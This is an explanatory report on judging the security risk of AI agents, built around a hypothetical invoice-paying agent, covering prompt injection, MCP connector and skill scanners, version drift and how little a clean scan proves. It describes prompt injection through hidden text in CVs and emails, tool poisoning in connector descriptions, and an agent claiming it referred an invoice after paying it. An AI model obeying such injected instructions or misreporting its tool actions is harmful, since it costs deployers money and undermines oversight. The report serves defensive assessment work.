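# Assessing the security risks of newly deployed AI systems when testing tools lag behind

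## What a deployed AI system consists of and how it is tested

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools so that it can take actions as well as produce text. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and process paperwork. Most agents use a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and continues it. The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent into use, assembles it from the model and other components, which several parties make and change. Security assessors have to examine the whole agent to judge what an attacker could make it do, how likely that is, and how much the deployer would lose.

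A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to handle its supplier invoices. The invoice agent reads supplier email, checks each invoice against the company's records and pays the small ones without human approval. Larger invoices go to a member of staff.

### The parts of an agent and who controls them

A vendor trains the model and usually runs it on its own computers. The deployer chooses a version, sends it text and gets text back, but generally cannot inspect the model's internal workings. The deployer also writes standing instructions that tell the model what its job is ("pay invoices that match an order, refer the rest"), and the deployer's software puts them before every task. The deployer can change these instructions at any time, but how reliably the model follows them depends on the vendor's training.

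A connector gives the agent access to a data source or tool, such as the company's mailbox or accounting software. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for linking models to tools. The deployer, the vendor or an outside developer may build the connector. It sends the model descriptions of its tools and the results of using them, so whoever controls the connector can insert text into the model's input. A skill is a package of instructions and code that adds an ability to an agent, and it often comes from a third party that the deployer has never dealt with.

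Memory consists of notes that the agent saves during one task and reads in a later one. The deployer owns the storage, but the content comes from whatever the agent has read, including email from strangers.

Permissions are the access rights and limits that the deployer sets for the agent. How reliably a limit holds depends on where it is set. The model will probably keep to a payment limit that appears only in the invoice agent's standing instructions, but it cannot exceed one that the payment system enforces.

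Six government agencies divide an agent in much the same way in their joint guidance of May 2026, ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (the initials stand for the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre). For the invoice agent the parts look like this:

| Part | Who controls it | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Vendor | An LLM on the vendor's computers |
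| Standing instructions | Deployer | Check invoices, pay small ones, refer the rest |
| Incoming data | Anyone who can send an email | 400 supplier emails a day |
| Connector | Its maker | Changes about once a week |
| Skill | Third party | One |
| Memory | Deployer owns the storage; outsiders' text feeds it | Notes from earlier invoices |
| Permissions | Deployer | Read access to 12,000 supplier records; payments of up to 2,000 euros each, at most 50 a day, without approval |
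| Later checks | Deployer | Finance staff reconcile the accounts every third day |

Staff reconcile the accounts by comparing the company's books with the payments that have left the bank. Until they do, a wrong payment below the limit may go unnoticed.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in data that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. David C gives a harmless example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and one candidate adds hidden text to their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system, because the model reads the hidden text along with the rest of the CV and may act on it.

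The name recalls SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. A carelessly written program pastes a visitor's input into a command, and if that input contains a command of its own, the database runs it. Parameterised queries solve this problem by sending the command and the input separately. The command has empty slots for the input, and the database treats whatever fills them as a value and never runs it.

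An LLM has no such slots. It takes in the deployer's instructions and the supplier's email as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probable next token from the whole sequence. Developers can mark the email as data, train the model to prioritize the deployer's instructions, or run a detector over incoming text. David C grants that these techniques can make attacks less likely to succeed. They all work by changing what the model will probably output, and none creates a boundary that the software enforces. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one databases have.

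That is a forecast based on how current models work, and he presents it as one; a different kind of model could prove it wrong. The record elsewhere in machine learning supports his forecast. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have worked for over a decade on adversarial examples, inputs crafted to make an image classifier err, and have made little progress on robustness. The paper also points out that ordinary computing has flaws nobody can patch, such as Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, and the protocol that routes traffic between the internet's networks, which is insecure by design. Engineers respond by patching particular exploits, making attacks harder and layering other defences around the weak part.

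David C makes a similar proposal for agents, calling the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". In security engineering, a confused deputy is a highly privileged component that an outsider without those privileges manipulates into acting on their behalf. A stranger cannot make a payment from the company's account, but can write to the invoice agent, which can make one. In the worst case, a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. David C adds that an LLM may be the wrong technology where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

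### The vocabulary of risk assessment

The terms for assessing such a danger are older than AI agents. The international standard ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which is broad enough to include unexpected benefits. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies to information systems and is more useful here.

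A threat is any circumstance or event that could harm the organisation through the system, such as a fraudster writing to the invoice agent or a clerk setting it up wrongly. A vulnerability is a property of the system that an attacker can use to cause a loss. Likelihood is the chance that the threat leads to harm within a stated period, such as the next year. Consequence, which NIST calls impact, is the size of the harm.

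Exposure means that a threat can reach a vulnerability and do damage through it. In NIST's example, an organisation that runs no database system has no exposure to SQL injection. NIST uses "residual risk" for the risk left after an organisation has applied its security measures. Residual exposure is the loss that remains possible after testing and safeguards, including through flaws nobody has found. Unlike residual risk, it does not account for how likely the loss is.

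NIST's procedure combines the terms in two steps, on a scale from Very Low to Very High. The assessor rates how likely someone is to attempt an attack, based on adversaries' intent, capability and choice of targets, and how likely an attempt is to do harm. One grid combines those two ratings into an overall likelihood, and a second combines that likelihood with the impact to give the level of risk. NIST offers the grids as examples, and an organisation may use another rule, such as taking the higher of the two likelihood ratings. The ratings are scores based on evidence and judgement, and NIST warns against reading them as likelihoods in the strict statistical sense. They are also coarse, with Moderate covering 21 to 79 on a scale of 100.

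For the invoice agent, two of the three ratings are fairly easy to defend. Payment fraud by email long predates AI, and anyone can write to the address that the agent reads, so a High rating for the likelihood of an attempt seems fair. The agent's permissions allow 50 payments of 2,000 euros a day, or 100,000 euros in total, and let it read 12,000 supplier records, so the company might rate the impact High as well. The third rating is the likelihood that an attempt succeeds. If the other two are High, NIST's grids give a Low risk when this rating is Very Low, a Moderate risk when it is Low or Moderate, and a High risk when it is anything above that. The result therefore depends on the rating for which a new system provides the least evidence.

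NIST lists what an assessor would normally consult for it:

- records of past attacks, successful and unsuccessful, and the rate at which the organisation detected them;
- security assessments, red-team reports and the results of monitoring;
- incident reports, and vendors' own reports of vulnerabilities.

Such records can go back decades for a database product, but they hardly exist for an agent whose connector changed last week, and even a report from last month describes a slightly different system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shortage for general-purpose AI as a whole, where capabilities grow rapidly and evidence about the risks is slow to emerge. Knowledge of vulnerabilities is also patchy. Prompt injection is well known in the field, but nobody can look up which messages would work against this particular agent through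 this version of its connector. Consequence is much easier to assess, because the deployer can infer much of it from the agent's permissions.

The ordinary procedure can underrate the risks of new systems. Where an assessor has identified no vulnerability or condition that a threat could use, NIST gives the threat "a very low likelihood of resulting in adverse impacts" and asks for no further work on it in that assessment. This is reasonable for a mature product that many people have examined with good tools. With a new agent, the assessor may have found nothing because no tool could check the right part of the system, yet the threat still gets the most favourable rating on the scale. NIST names undiscovered vulnerabilities as a source of uncertainty and suggests reporting a range of values instead of a single one. Before any testing, the range for the invoice agent's missing rating would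 be Very Low to Very High, which is too wide to be of much use, and the company has to test the agent to narrow it.

### Four kinds of assessment tool

An assessment tool is any repeatable way to look for vulnerabilities, and two of the four common kinds consist mostly of people.

| Kind | What it takes in | What it observes | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Code, configuration files or a running service | Matches with known patterns of flaws, or replies to stock probes | A list of suspected flaws, usually with a severity for each |
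| Benchmark | A model or agent, with a fixed set of tasks and attack attempts | Whether each attempt reaches its goal, often in a simulated workplace | An attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal |
| Penetration test | The deployer's system or a copy of it, an agreed scope, and some days or weeks of specialists' time | What the testers manage to read, change or send | The flaws they exploited, with evidence and proposed repairs |
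| Red-team exercise | A working organisation, an adversary to imitate and a goal | How far the team gets, and whether the staff notice | An account of the attack and of the defences that held or failed |

These methods give different information about the invoice agent. A scanner can check the code of the connector and the skill in minutes and might find a password that a developer left in a file. It cannot show how the model will respond to a new email, and it also misses some flaws and flags some sound code. A benchmark tests the model's responses, but typically with a standard set of tools and messages, so its score measures the model and is only indirect evidence about the company's agent. Penetration testers examine the company's own system as it is at the time of the test. A red team might try to get one false invoice paid, which would also show whether the finance staff catch the payment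 when they reconcile the accounts.

Repeating tests matters more with agents than with ordinary software because, as ASD's ACSC warns, the same input can lead an agent to different actions on different runs. A single failed attack is therefore weak evidence that the attack does not work, so testers have to repeat it many times and report how often it succeeded.

"Red-teaming" also has more than one meaning. Sinha and colleagues draw on a systematic review of 69 papers about red-teaming in conventional cyber security and 99 about red-teaming of AI. None of the cyber security papers mentioned a team exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported scanning the target, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software. Commercial testers may work differently from what published papers describe, and practice has probably changed since. Still, a deployer who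 buys a "red-team exercise" should ask which kind it is. An attack on the invoice agent could start with an email, pass through the model and the connector, and end in the accounting system. A team that tests only models would stop at the model's output, while one that tests only ordinary software might never send the email.

Testing each part separately does not solve this problem. Sinha and colleagues note that components that are safe on their own can interact to make a system vulnerable, and that a secure system can contain insecure components if the right controls surround them. A company could therefore have scans of the connector and the skill that found no issues, and a good benchmark score for the model, but no test result for the complete invoice agent that pays its suppliers.

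## Four ways in which testing falls behind deployment

Assessment lag occurs when a system is in use but no current tool can test the relevant part of it as it now runs. The term does not cover a company that could scan its connector today but has not yet done so. The lag applies to a particular part of the system. For example, the company with the invoice agent can check at any time whether the payment system refuses a payment of 2,001 euros, but it may have no good way to find out how the agent would treat a malicious email after last week's connector update.

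Testing can fall behind for four reasons, each with its own remedy.

| Problem | In the invoice agent | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No test exists for the component | No tool tests the running connector for flaws specific to MCP | Build a test, or hire specialists to examine the connector by hand |
| The test contains only old attacks | A scanner compares the skill's text with published examples of hidden instructions | Add new attacks, including some devised for this agent |
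| The test observes the wrong thing | A tool grades the agent's replies and ignores its payments | Record the tool calls and their effects |
| The tested version has changed | The connector's maker has released an update since the test | Test again, or control when updates take effect |

Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. If the company retests its agent every night with a tool that reads only the replies, the results will be up to date but won't cover the payments.

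### Components without a test

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) came out in November 2024. By May 2026, the internet-scanning company Censys could find about 21,000 publicly reachable MCP servers, the programs that provide connectors. Padilla (2026) reports in *Exposed by Design* that existing security tools did not test for flaws specific to the protocol, such as instructions hidden in a tool's description. Padilla, an independent security researcher, presents his July 2026 study, which came 20 months after the protocol's launch, as the first to test how live, internet-facing servers behave. Earlier researchers had analysed tens of thousands of registry entries and code repositories without contacting a running server. One team had contacted 7,973 live servers, but only to see how they checked a caller's identity.

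Padilla wrote a testing tool called Corvus and ran it on 414 servers. He confirmed 68 vulnerabilities by hand and reported them to the maintainers. He has not yet measured how often the tool's individual modules are right, so the 68 confirmed cases are much more reliable than his totals for each type of flaw. The claim that Corvus was the first tool of its kind also comes from Padilla, who publishes it. Before Corvus, penetration testers could have examined a single server by hand if they knew what to look for, but most deployers had no test they could run themselves.

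### Tests that contain only old attacks

Even when a test exists, it may recognise only the attacks its makers had seen. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry, a directory in which anyone can publish a server. The scanner checked for eight problems, including tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model. It had four patterns for tool poisoning, based on published attacks, and found no cases. Statistically, this puts the share of servers that match those patterns below about 0.03%, but the share with hidden instructions in other wording could be higher. Kraishan acknowledges that the scanner would miss disguised instructions.

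Padilla reports tool poisoning on 11% of the servers he tested. This does not contradict the other result, because his category also includes servers that change their tool definitions mid-session, and he tested a different set of servers with modules of unknown accuracy. Corvus, too, relies on a fixed list to detect hidden instructions in descriptions, which contains 47 known templates. An adaptive attacker, who changes method until something works, can avoid the wording on either list. A tool's makers can extend its list as researchers publish new attacks, but the list will always lag behind an attacker who does not publish.

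### Tests that observe words and not actions

Many AI testing tools were first built for chatbots, where a harmful reply is the main concern. An agent can also do harm through a tool call, which is a request from the model to use one of its tools. If the invoice agent's connector sends a payment and the agent then replies "I have referred this invoice to staff", a test that grades only the reply would record a pass.

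PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for red-teaming AI, sends adversarial messages to a model or agent, scores the responses and keeps a log. *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that PyRIT "does not natively observe actual tool invocations". If an agent writes that it will disable a firewall, PyRIT can score that sentence but does not check whether the agent tried to disable it. The Alliance advises testers to collect separate records of the tool calls and compare them with what the agent said.

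That warning is slightly too broad. PyRIT's documentation page *OpenAI Responses Target* describes a way of connecting to certain models that does handle tool calls. In *FEAT*, a change proposed to PyRIT's code in May, ValbuenaVC (2026) called support elsewhere in the toolkit "fragmented" and noted that PyRIT did not recognise MCP servers at all. The proposal, which was still open in early June, would let testers see which tools a model tries to use without running them. *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, dates two major releases to July and September. The Alliance's finding therefore applies to an older version, and a deployer should check the current one. Even a complete record of the calls a model requests would not show what a deployed agent's connectors did with them.

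NVIDIA's scanner, garak, has a similar limitation. Its documentation, as of June 2026, describes a probe for agents with tools, in which a second model analyses each tool, writes attacks and uses the conversation with the agent to judge whether they worked. If the tester does not supply a list of tools, garak prompts the agent for one, so any tool the agent omits may go untested.

Microsoft has built a different tool for this purpose, RAMPART, which it released in May 2026 and which runs on top of PyRIT. RAMPART's checks cover which tools an agent uses and what side effects follow, according to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity*. A test of the invoice agent could fail whenever a payment goes out, whatever the agent writes. However, according to Microsoft's *Overview* of the framework, the deployer writes the adapter that connects RAMPART to the agent, and a poor adapter could leave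 tool calls out of the record. RAMPART also came with only one class of attack, prompt injection, though this is probably the right one to start with for the invoice agent.

Some current tools can observe tool calls, but a deployer cannot assume that a given test observed them. The company should ask its tester what evidence counted as a successful attack. If the tester relied only on the agent's own report of what it did, the test has not covered the payments.

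### Versions that change after the test

Even a good test can apply to a version that is no longer running. Kraishan's study includes the largest measurement of this problem for connectors. In August 2026 Kraishan downloaded the entire public registry, which held 21,643 servers and 72,606 published versions from the previous eleven months. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared the server's description, software packages and internet address in each version with those in the next.

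Of those 8,900 servers, 51.1% had changed in at least one way. In 40.6% the change was silent, so the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. The most worrying group is the 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different host under the same name, because the protocol does not notify existing users of the move. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

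These percentages exclude servers with only one version, which make up 59% of the registry. Of all servers, 21% changed and 1.7% moved host. Many of the silent changes only reword a description on a registry page, which doesn't necessarily affect an agent. The census also misses changes that probably matter more, because the registry does not record tool definitions, the text that describes each tool to a model. A server's maker can rewrite these without leaving any trace in the registry. The figures could therefore overstate or understate how many changes would invalidate a test.

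Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was 0 days and the mean was 10.3 days. Kraishan infers that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day. That inference seems too strong, because the median excludes every server that never changed, and corrections made on the day of publication do not affect a company that installs the server months later.

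Padilla searched for live servers four times in July 2026. Of the 464 that responded on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) had stopped responding three days later. Many were probably temporary, such as previews of unfinished software or programs on developers' laptops. The scans covered only servers that anyone can reach over the internet, and a connector that a company pays for is likely to be far more stable. The scans cannot show whether anyone reviewed a server before it went online, although Padilla takes the turnover as evidence that developers skip security review. They do show that a public server can go offline soon after someone reports on it, and the same code may reappear at another address with nothing to link it to the report.

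### How long a test result stays valid

A simple model shows how quickly results go out of date. Suppose that changes arrive at random at an average rate r, independently of one another, and that the company tests at regular intervals of length T. The chance that no change has arrived by time t after a test is e^(−rt). Averaging this over the interval between two tests gives the share of time for which the last test describes the running system:

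(1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

The invoice agent's connector changes about once a week, so r is 1 per week. The share is about 8% with quarterly tests, where T is 13 weeks, and 63% with weekly tests. The second column of results gives the shares if only one update in four could affect the test.

| Time between tests | One relevant change a week | One relevant change every four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| A day | 93% | 98% |
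| A week | 63% | 88% |
| A month | 23% | 61% |
| A quarter | 8% | 30% |
| A year | 2% | 8% |

With weekly changes, the company would have to test about every day and a half to have a valid result 90% of the time. Few companies could afford penetration tests that often, though automated testing might be feasible.

The model assumes that a test takes no time. If penetration testers examine a fixed copy of the agent and deliver their report two weeks later, the chance that the connector has not changed in the meantime is e^(−2), or about 14%, so the report is probably already out of date.

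The formula also assumes random timing. Real updates often come in bursts separated by long quiet periods, which makes the valid share higher than the formula gives for the same average rate. If the connector's maker releases an update every Monday, the company can test every Monday afternoon and have a valid result for nearly the whole week. If it tested every Sunday evening instead, each result would be valid for only a few hours.

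The formula is also too pessimistic because it counts every change as invalidating the whole result. A correction to the connector's help page does not affect any security test. A new connector version does not affect a benchmark score for the model alone, or invalidate a test of the payment limit if the payment system enforces that limit separately. The rate r should therefore include only changes that could alter the particular result, and the company needs some information about each update to identify them. When a connector runs on its maker's computers, the company may not even know that an update has happened.

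Changes to other parts of the system make test results go out of date faster. The vendor may update the model, and the company may edit its standing instructions. The agent's memory also grows, so results from a test with empty memory may not apply to an agent with six months of notes. An out-of-date result can still be correct, because the new version may behave the same way as the old one, but the test is no longer direct evidence of how the system behaves.

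### How many organisations test before deployment

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), a survey report published in January, 64% of organisations said they had a process for assessing the security of their AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. The 64% includes 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them once. About a third have no process for checking AI security before deployment.

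The rise is large and probably reflects real concern, since 87% of respondents named AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. But the existence of a process does not show how good it is. The 64% could include an organisation that sends the vendor a questionnaire and one that attacks a copy of its agent every night. The published percentages do not distinguish tests that examine replies from tests that record actions, or chat assistants from agents that make payments.

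The table above gives a rough idea of the consequences for the 24% of organisations that assess a tool only once. If an agent has one relevant change a week, a single test before launch describes the running system for about 2% of the first year. Periodic review is better, but the 40% figure doesn't show how often reviews happen, and the Forum describes them as taking place before deployment. Some of these organisations may never test a system again once it is in use.

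### Whether the lag is temporary

Tool makers are catching up with agents. RAMPART addresses a weakness that the Cloud Security Alliance found in PyRIT, and it appeared a few weeks before the Alliance published its evaluation. Giskard's *Release Notes* (2026) record a similar change in a commercial product. The company had built its testing platform around chatbots, but the version of 1 September can test any AI agent. Padilla has released Corvus as open-source software. A deployer who could not test a connector's behaviour in 2025 may well be able to do so now.

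The opposing argument, that AI systems change faster than the tools for testing them, does not require change to be accelerating. Testing can lag as long as new kinds of component keep appearing. Neither MCP study shows acceleration. Kraishan's registry data cover less than a year and show no trend, and Padilla attributes the growth in his list of possible servers mostly to better indexing by his sources. If one new kind of component arrived each year and testers needed 20 months to produce a usable test, as they did for MCP servers according to Padilla, an average of 1.7 kinds would be in use without a test (one a year multiplied by 20/12 of a year). If testers cut the delay to five months, the average would fall to 0.4. These inputs are illustrative, but the lag disappears only if the delay falls to zero or new kinds stop arriving.

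Whether testing can catch up therefore depends on the cause. The lack of a test for any one component is probably temporary, as is the use of tests that observe only words, because engineers know what to build. Lists of old attacks will need updating for as long as attackers invent new ones. When a system changes after a test, a better tool helps mainly if it is practical to run after every change. RAMPART can run automatically whenever a developer changes the agent's code, but an update on someone else's server does not trigger it.

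The deployer can address this without waiting for better tools. Kraishan recommends pinning, in which the user's software stores a fingerprint of the approved package and the address of the approved host, and reports any difference. Pinning works well for a package that the company runs on its own computers, but it is weaker for a connector that runs elsewhere, because the code can change while the address stays the same. The company with the invoice agent could run its connector itself, accept updates once a month and test each one before it goes live. It would then always have tested the version in use, but it might wait up to a month for a security fix.

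## What a clean test result shows

Suppose the company with the invoice agent pins its connector to one version and scans that version, and the scanner reports no vulnerabilities. This clean result applies to the version in use, but it may still be weak evidence that the connector is secure, because scanners miss flaws. How much the company can conclude depends on the scanner's error rates and on how likely a flaw seemed before the scan.

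### Bayes' rule for a clean result

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of truly vulnerable cases that a tool flags. Specificity is the share of sound cases that it does not flag, so a tool with 95% specificity raises a false alarm on 5% of sound cases. The company instead wants the probability that its connector is vulnerable given a clean scan, which Bayes' rule relates to sensitivity and specificity.

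Suppose a scanner with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity tests 1,000 connectors, of which 100 are vulnerable. It misses 10 of the vulnerable connectors and passes 855 of the 900 sound ones. That makes 865 clean results, of which 10, or 1.2%, belong to vulnerable connectors. A clean result therefore lowers the probability that a connector is vulnerable from 10% to 1.2%.

The general rule is simpler in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. Vulnerable cases pass the scan at a rate of 1 − sensitivity, and sound cases pass at a rate equal to the specificity, so

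odds after a clean result = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

For the scanner above, the ratio on the right is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. A clean result is more reassuring when the ratio is smaller. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of a flaw unchanged, and a ratio above 1 raises them.

Even with perfect specificity, the ratio cannot fall below 1 − sensitivity. A clean result from a scanner that finds 20% of flaws therefore cannot lower a 10% probability of a flaw below 8.2%. The ratio equals 1 whenever the tool flags vulnerable and sound cases equally often, as a program would if it flagged every sixth connector without examining any of them.

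The 10% is only an example. A company that starts from 2% or 40% can use the same ratio, as long as the scanner's error rates apply to its kind of connector.

### A scanner that did no better than chance

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from the University of Georgia and Amazon Web Services, tested Cisco's open-source scanner for MCP servers. They wrote malicious modifications for 31 real MCP servers, imitating an attacker who has taken over a software package, then ran an agent with these servers and recorded each session. The scanner checked the tool descriptions from each session against its built-in patterns. It flagged nearly the same share of malicious sessions (15.9% of 731) as of other sessions (16.3% of 1,140).

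The ratio for a clean result is 0.841/0.837, or about 1.005. If the company thought there was a 10% chance that someone had tampered with its connector, its estimate should still be about 10% after a clean scan. A flag would also barely change the estimate, lowering it to 9.8%.

King and colleagues counted a session as malicious only if a modified server ran and their sensors recorded the attack taking effect. The other 1,140 sessions include some in which a modified server was present but its attack never took effect. If the scanner flagged one of those, the flag was correct about the server but was counted as a false alarm. The false-alarm rate on untouched servers may therefore be lower than 16.3%. Even so, a clean result would not be much more useful. If the sensitivity stayed at 15.9% and there were no false alarms, a clean scan would only lower a 10% probability of a malicious session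 to 8.5%.

The sensitivity was measured with one configuration and one set of attacks. King and colleagues ran the scanner with its pattern rules alone and left its optional LLM analysis off. They also wrote the attacks themselves, and many of the 731 sessions repeat the same modification. Of the 82 malicious modifications, 52 changed what a server did but not its tool descriptions, so no rule that checks descriptions could have found them. Most of the other misses were hidden instructions worded in ways the patterns did not cover. Real attackers could easily use either method, but nobody knows how often they do.

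King and colleagues also tested Falco, an open-source rule engine that watches a running system for suspicious requests to the operating system. Falco flagged every session, malicious or not. Its default rules are meant for servers, where opening a command shell is unusual, but the agent in the study opened one routinely. With these rules, Falco would never give this company a clean result. When the team ranked sessions by how many different rules each had triggered, a malicious session outranked a non-malicious one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. King and colleagues had to adapt Falco's rules to their recordings, and a security team that tuned the rules to its own agent would probably do better.

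### Who decides which cases are unsafe

Measuring a scanner's sensitivity requires knowing which cases are truly unsafe. Three recent studies of scanners for agent skills determined this in different ways, and each study's method limits what its results can show.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. The scanners were VirusTotal, which collects the verdicts of about 70 antivirus engines; a static analyser, which searches code and text for risky patterns; and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which uses rules and an LLM to assess what a skill instructs an agent to do. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and 468 skills were flagged by all three.

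The 81.9% partly reflects how often SkillSpector flags skills. It flagged 49% of all skills, against 8% for VirusTotal and 7% for the static analyser, and it accounts for 91% of the cases with a single flag. Koc and colleagues therefore also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between 0.045 and 0.082 for the three pairs of scanners, so they agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

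The study uses the registry's own verdict on each skill as its reference judgement. An LLM produces that verdict after reading the three scanners' results and other information about the skill, so the verdict is unsuitable for measuring the scanners' accuracy. Koc and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusions to disagreement. All of them work for either NVIDIA or the foundation behind OpenClaw, so they have an interest in the subject.

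Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, had people judge skills from the same registry instead. They began with results from an LLM-based scanner, a static analyser and VirusTotal. All three scanners gave usable results for 61,990 skills, but only 446 were flagged by all three. Keeping only skills whose archived files exactly matched the scanned version left 276. Two annotators with five and seven years of experience judged 180 of these without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

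The annotators flagged a skill if it showed a definite concern that warranted human review, a much lower bar than malice. By that standard, the LLM scanner found 61% of the skills that deserved a flag, VirusTotal 25% and the static analyser 22%. Among skills that no scanner had flagged, the annotators judged that 24.16% deserved a flag, after weighting the sample to represent all 276. Because the 276 are not a random sample of the registry, and other reviewers might set a different threshold, this does not mean that a quarter of clean skills on ClawHub are dangerous.

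*Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines 13 public collections into a benchmark of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills, using the labels from those collections. It excludes 34 skills that some collections labelled malicious and others benign. The labels are based on a mixture of evidence, including human review, observed behaviour and the knowledge that researchers had built some skills to be malicious. On a test set drawn from three of the collections, Cisco's skill scanner detected 2.5% of the malicious skills and NVIDIA's SkillSpector detected none. A third scanner, SkillFortify, detected 25.3% but also flagged 49.9% of the benign skills.

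A deployer would probably get better figures than these. The scanners received only each skill's main instruction text, without the accompanying code, and SkillSpector ran with its LLM switched off. SkillFortify's false alarms came almost entirely from one collection.

Wang and colleagues trained simple text classifiers on the same data. The best one scored 0.93 out of 1 on test skills from the same collections as the training skills, but only 0.67 on skills from other collections. The score averages performance on malicious and benign skills. A vendor that quotes only a score for skills from the collections it trained on gives a deployer little idea of how its tool will perform on an unfamiliar skill.

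### Why scanners disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the tools inspect different things. In Koc and colleagues' data, VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills labelled malicious in the registry, and SkillSpector flagged 7%. For skills labelled suspicious, the figures were 13% and 75%. Antivirus engines look for known malware in a skill's bundled files, whereas SkillSpector assesses whether the instructions require too much authority or conceal what they do. The registry's verdicts drew on the scanners' results, which explains some of this pattern, but the pattern also fits how the tools work. None of the three scanners flagged 50 of the 206 malicious skills, and those verdicts were based on other information, such as the skill's source.

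The same problem affects connectors. A tool's description can be accurate and harmless while the code behind it passes unchecked outside input to a dangerous operation. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a tool to find such flaws. It traces how data flows through a server's code, then tries to make an agent trigger the suspected flaw, and counts a finding only when it observes the effect. They compared it with two existing scanners on 130 servers with known flaws of this type and 130 that two security experts had checked and found free of them.

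Cisco's MCP scanner, this time with its LLM analysis turned on, found 35 of the 130 flawed servers and wrongly flagged 32 of the sound ones. Sun and colleagues attribute both kinds of error to its reliance on descriptions, which make powerful but sound tools look dangerous and don't show how the code handles its input. MCPSafetyScanner, which probes a running server without analysing its code, found 47 flawed servers and wrongly flagged 56 sound ones. VIPER-MCP found 120 and wrongly flagged none.

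However, Sun and colleagues were testing their own tool, VIPER-MCP, and 67 of the 130 flawed servers were in the test because it had already found them. If it found all 67 again, it found 53 of the other 63, a sensitivity of 84% instead of the overall 92%. That is still far better than either rival. The figure also applies to only three kinds of flaw, through which an attacker could run commands, send network requests to forbidden addresses or reach files outside a permitted folder. The ten servers that VIPER-MCP missed had flaws of other kinds. A clean result is therefore good evidence that a server lacks those three kinds of flaw, but it doesn't show whether a tool's description contains hidden instructions.

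Some flaws appear only when components are used together. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one skill that saves a backup of passwords in a shared folder and another that uploads that folder's contents to get technical support. Each has a legitimate purpose, but together they can publish the passwords. Most scanners would miss this because they check skills one at a time. Gandhi and colleagues built a scanner that also checks combinations, ran it on 1,587 public skills and found two such cases.

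Three analysts confirmed 53 of the 59 flaws that the same scanner reported within individual skills, so its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, was 90%. Precision is useful to whoever follows up the flags, but it doesn't measure how reliable a clean result is, because it leaves out the flaws that the tool missed. A scanner that reported only one of a thousand flaws, with no false alarms, would have a precision of 100%.

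Tools that send attacks to a model can also misjudge whether an attack worked. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compared the versions of garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval available in late 2024, checking their judgements against more than a thousand model responses labelled by hand. In the worst case, a tool misjudged 37% of successful attacks. Tools that used an LLM as the judge were more reliable than those that searched responses for particular words. All four tools have probably changed a great deal since then, so the 37% is of historical interest, but a deployer can still ask how a tool decides that an attack has failed.

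The last column of the table gives the probability of a flaw after a clean result, calculated using Bayes' rule from the published rates and an assumed 10% probability before the test. A "flaw" is whatever the study was testing for.

| Tool and study | Sensitivity | False alarms | Ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco MCP scanner, rules only (King and colleagues) | 15.9% | 16.3% | 1.005 | 10.0% |
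| Cisco MCP scanner with LLM (Sun and colleagues) | 26.9% | 24.6% | 0.97 | 9.7% |
| MCPSafetyScanner (Sun and colleagues) | 36.2% | 43.1% | 1.12 | 11.1% |
| VIPER-MCP (Sun and colleagues) | 92.3% | 0% | 0.08 | 0.8% |
| LLM scanner for skills (Xiong and Zhang) | 61.1% | 18.7% | 0.48 | 5.1% |
| Static analyser (Xiong and Zhang) | 21.7% | 4.6% | 0.82 | 8.4% |
| VirusTotal (Xiong and Zhang) | 25.1% | 15.5% | 0.89 | 9.0% |
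| Cisco skill scanner (Wang and colleagues) | 2.5% | 1.1% | 0.99 | 9.9% |
| SkillFortify (Wang and colleagues) | 25.3% | 49.9% | 1.49 | 14.2% |
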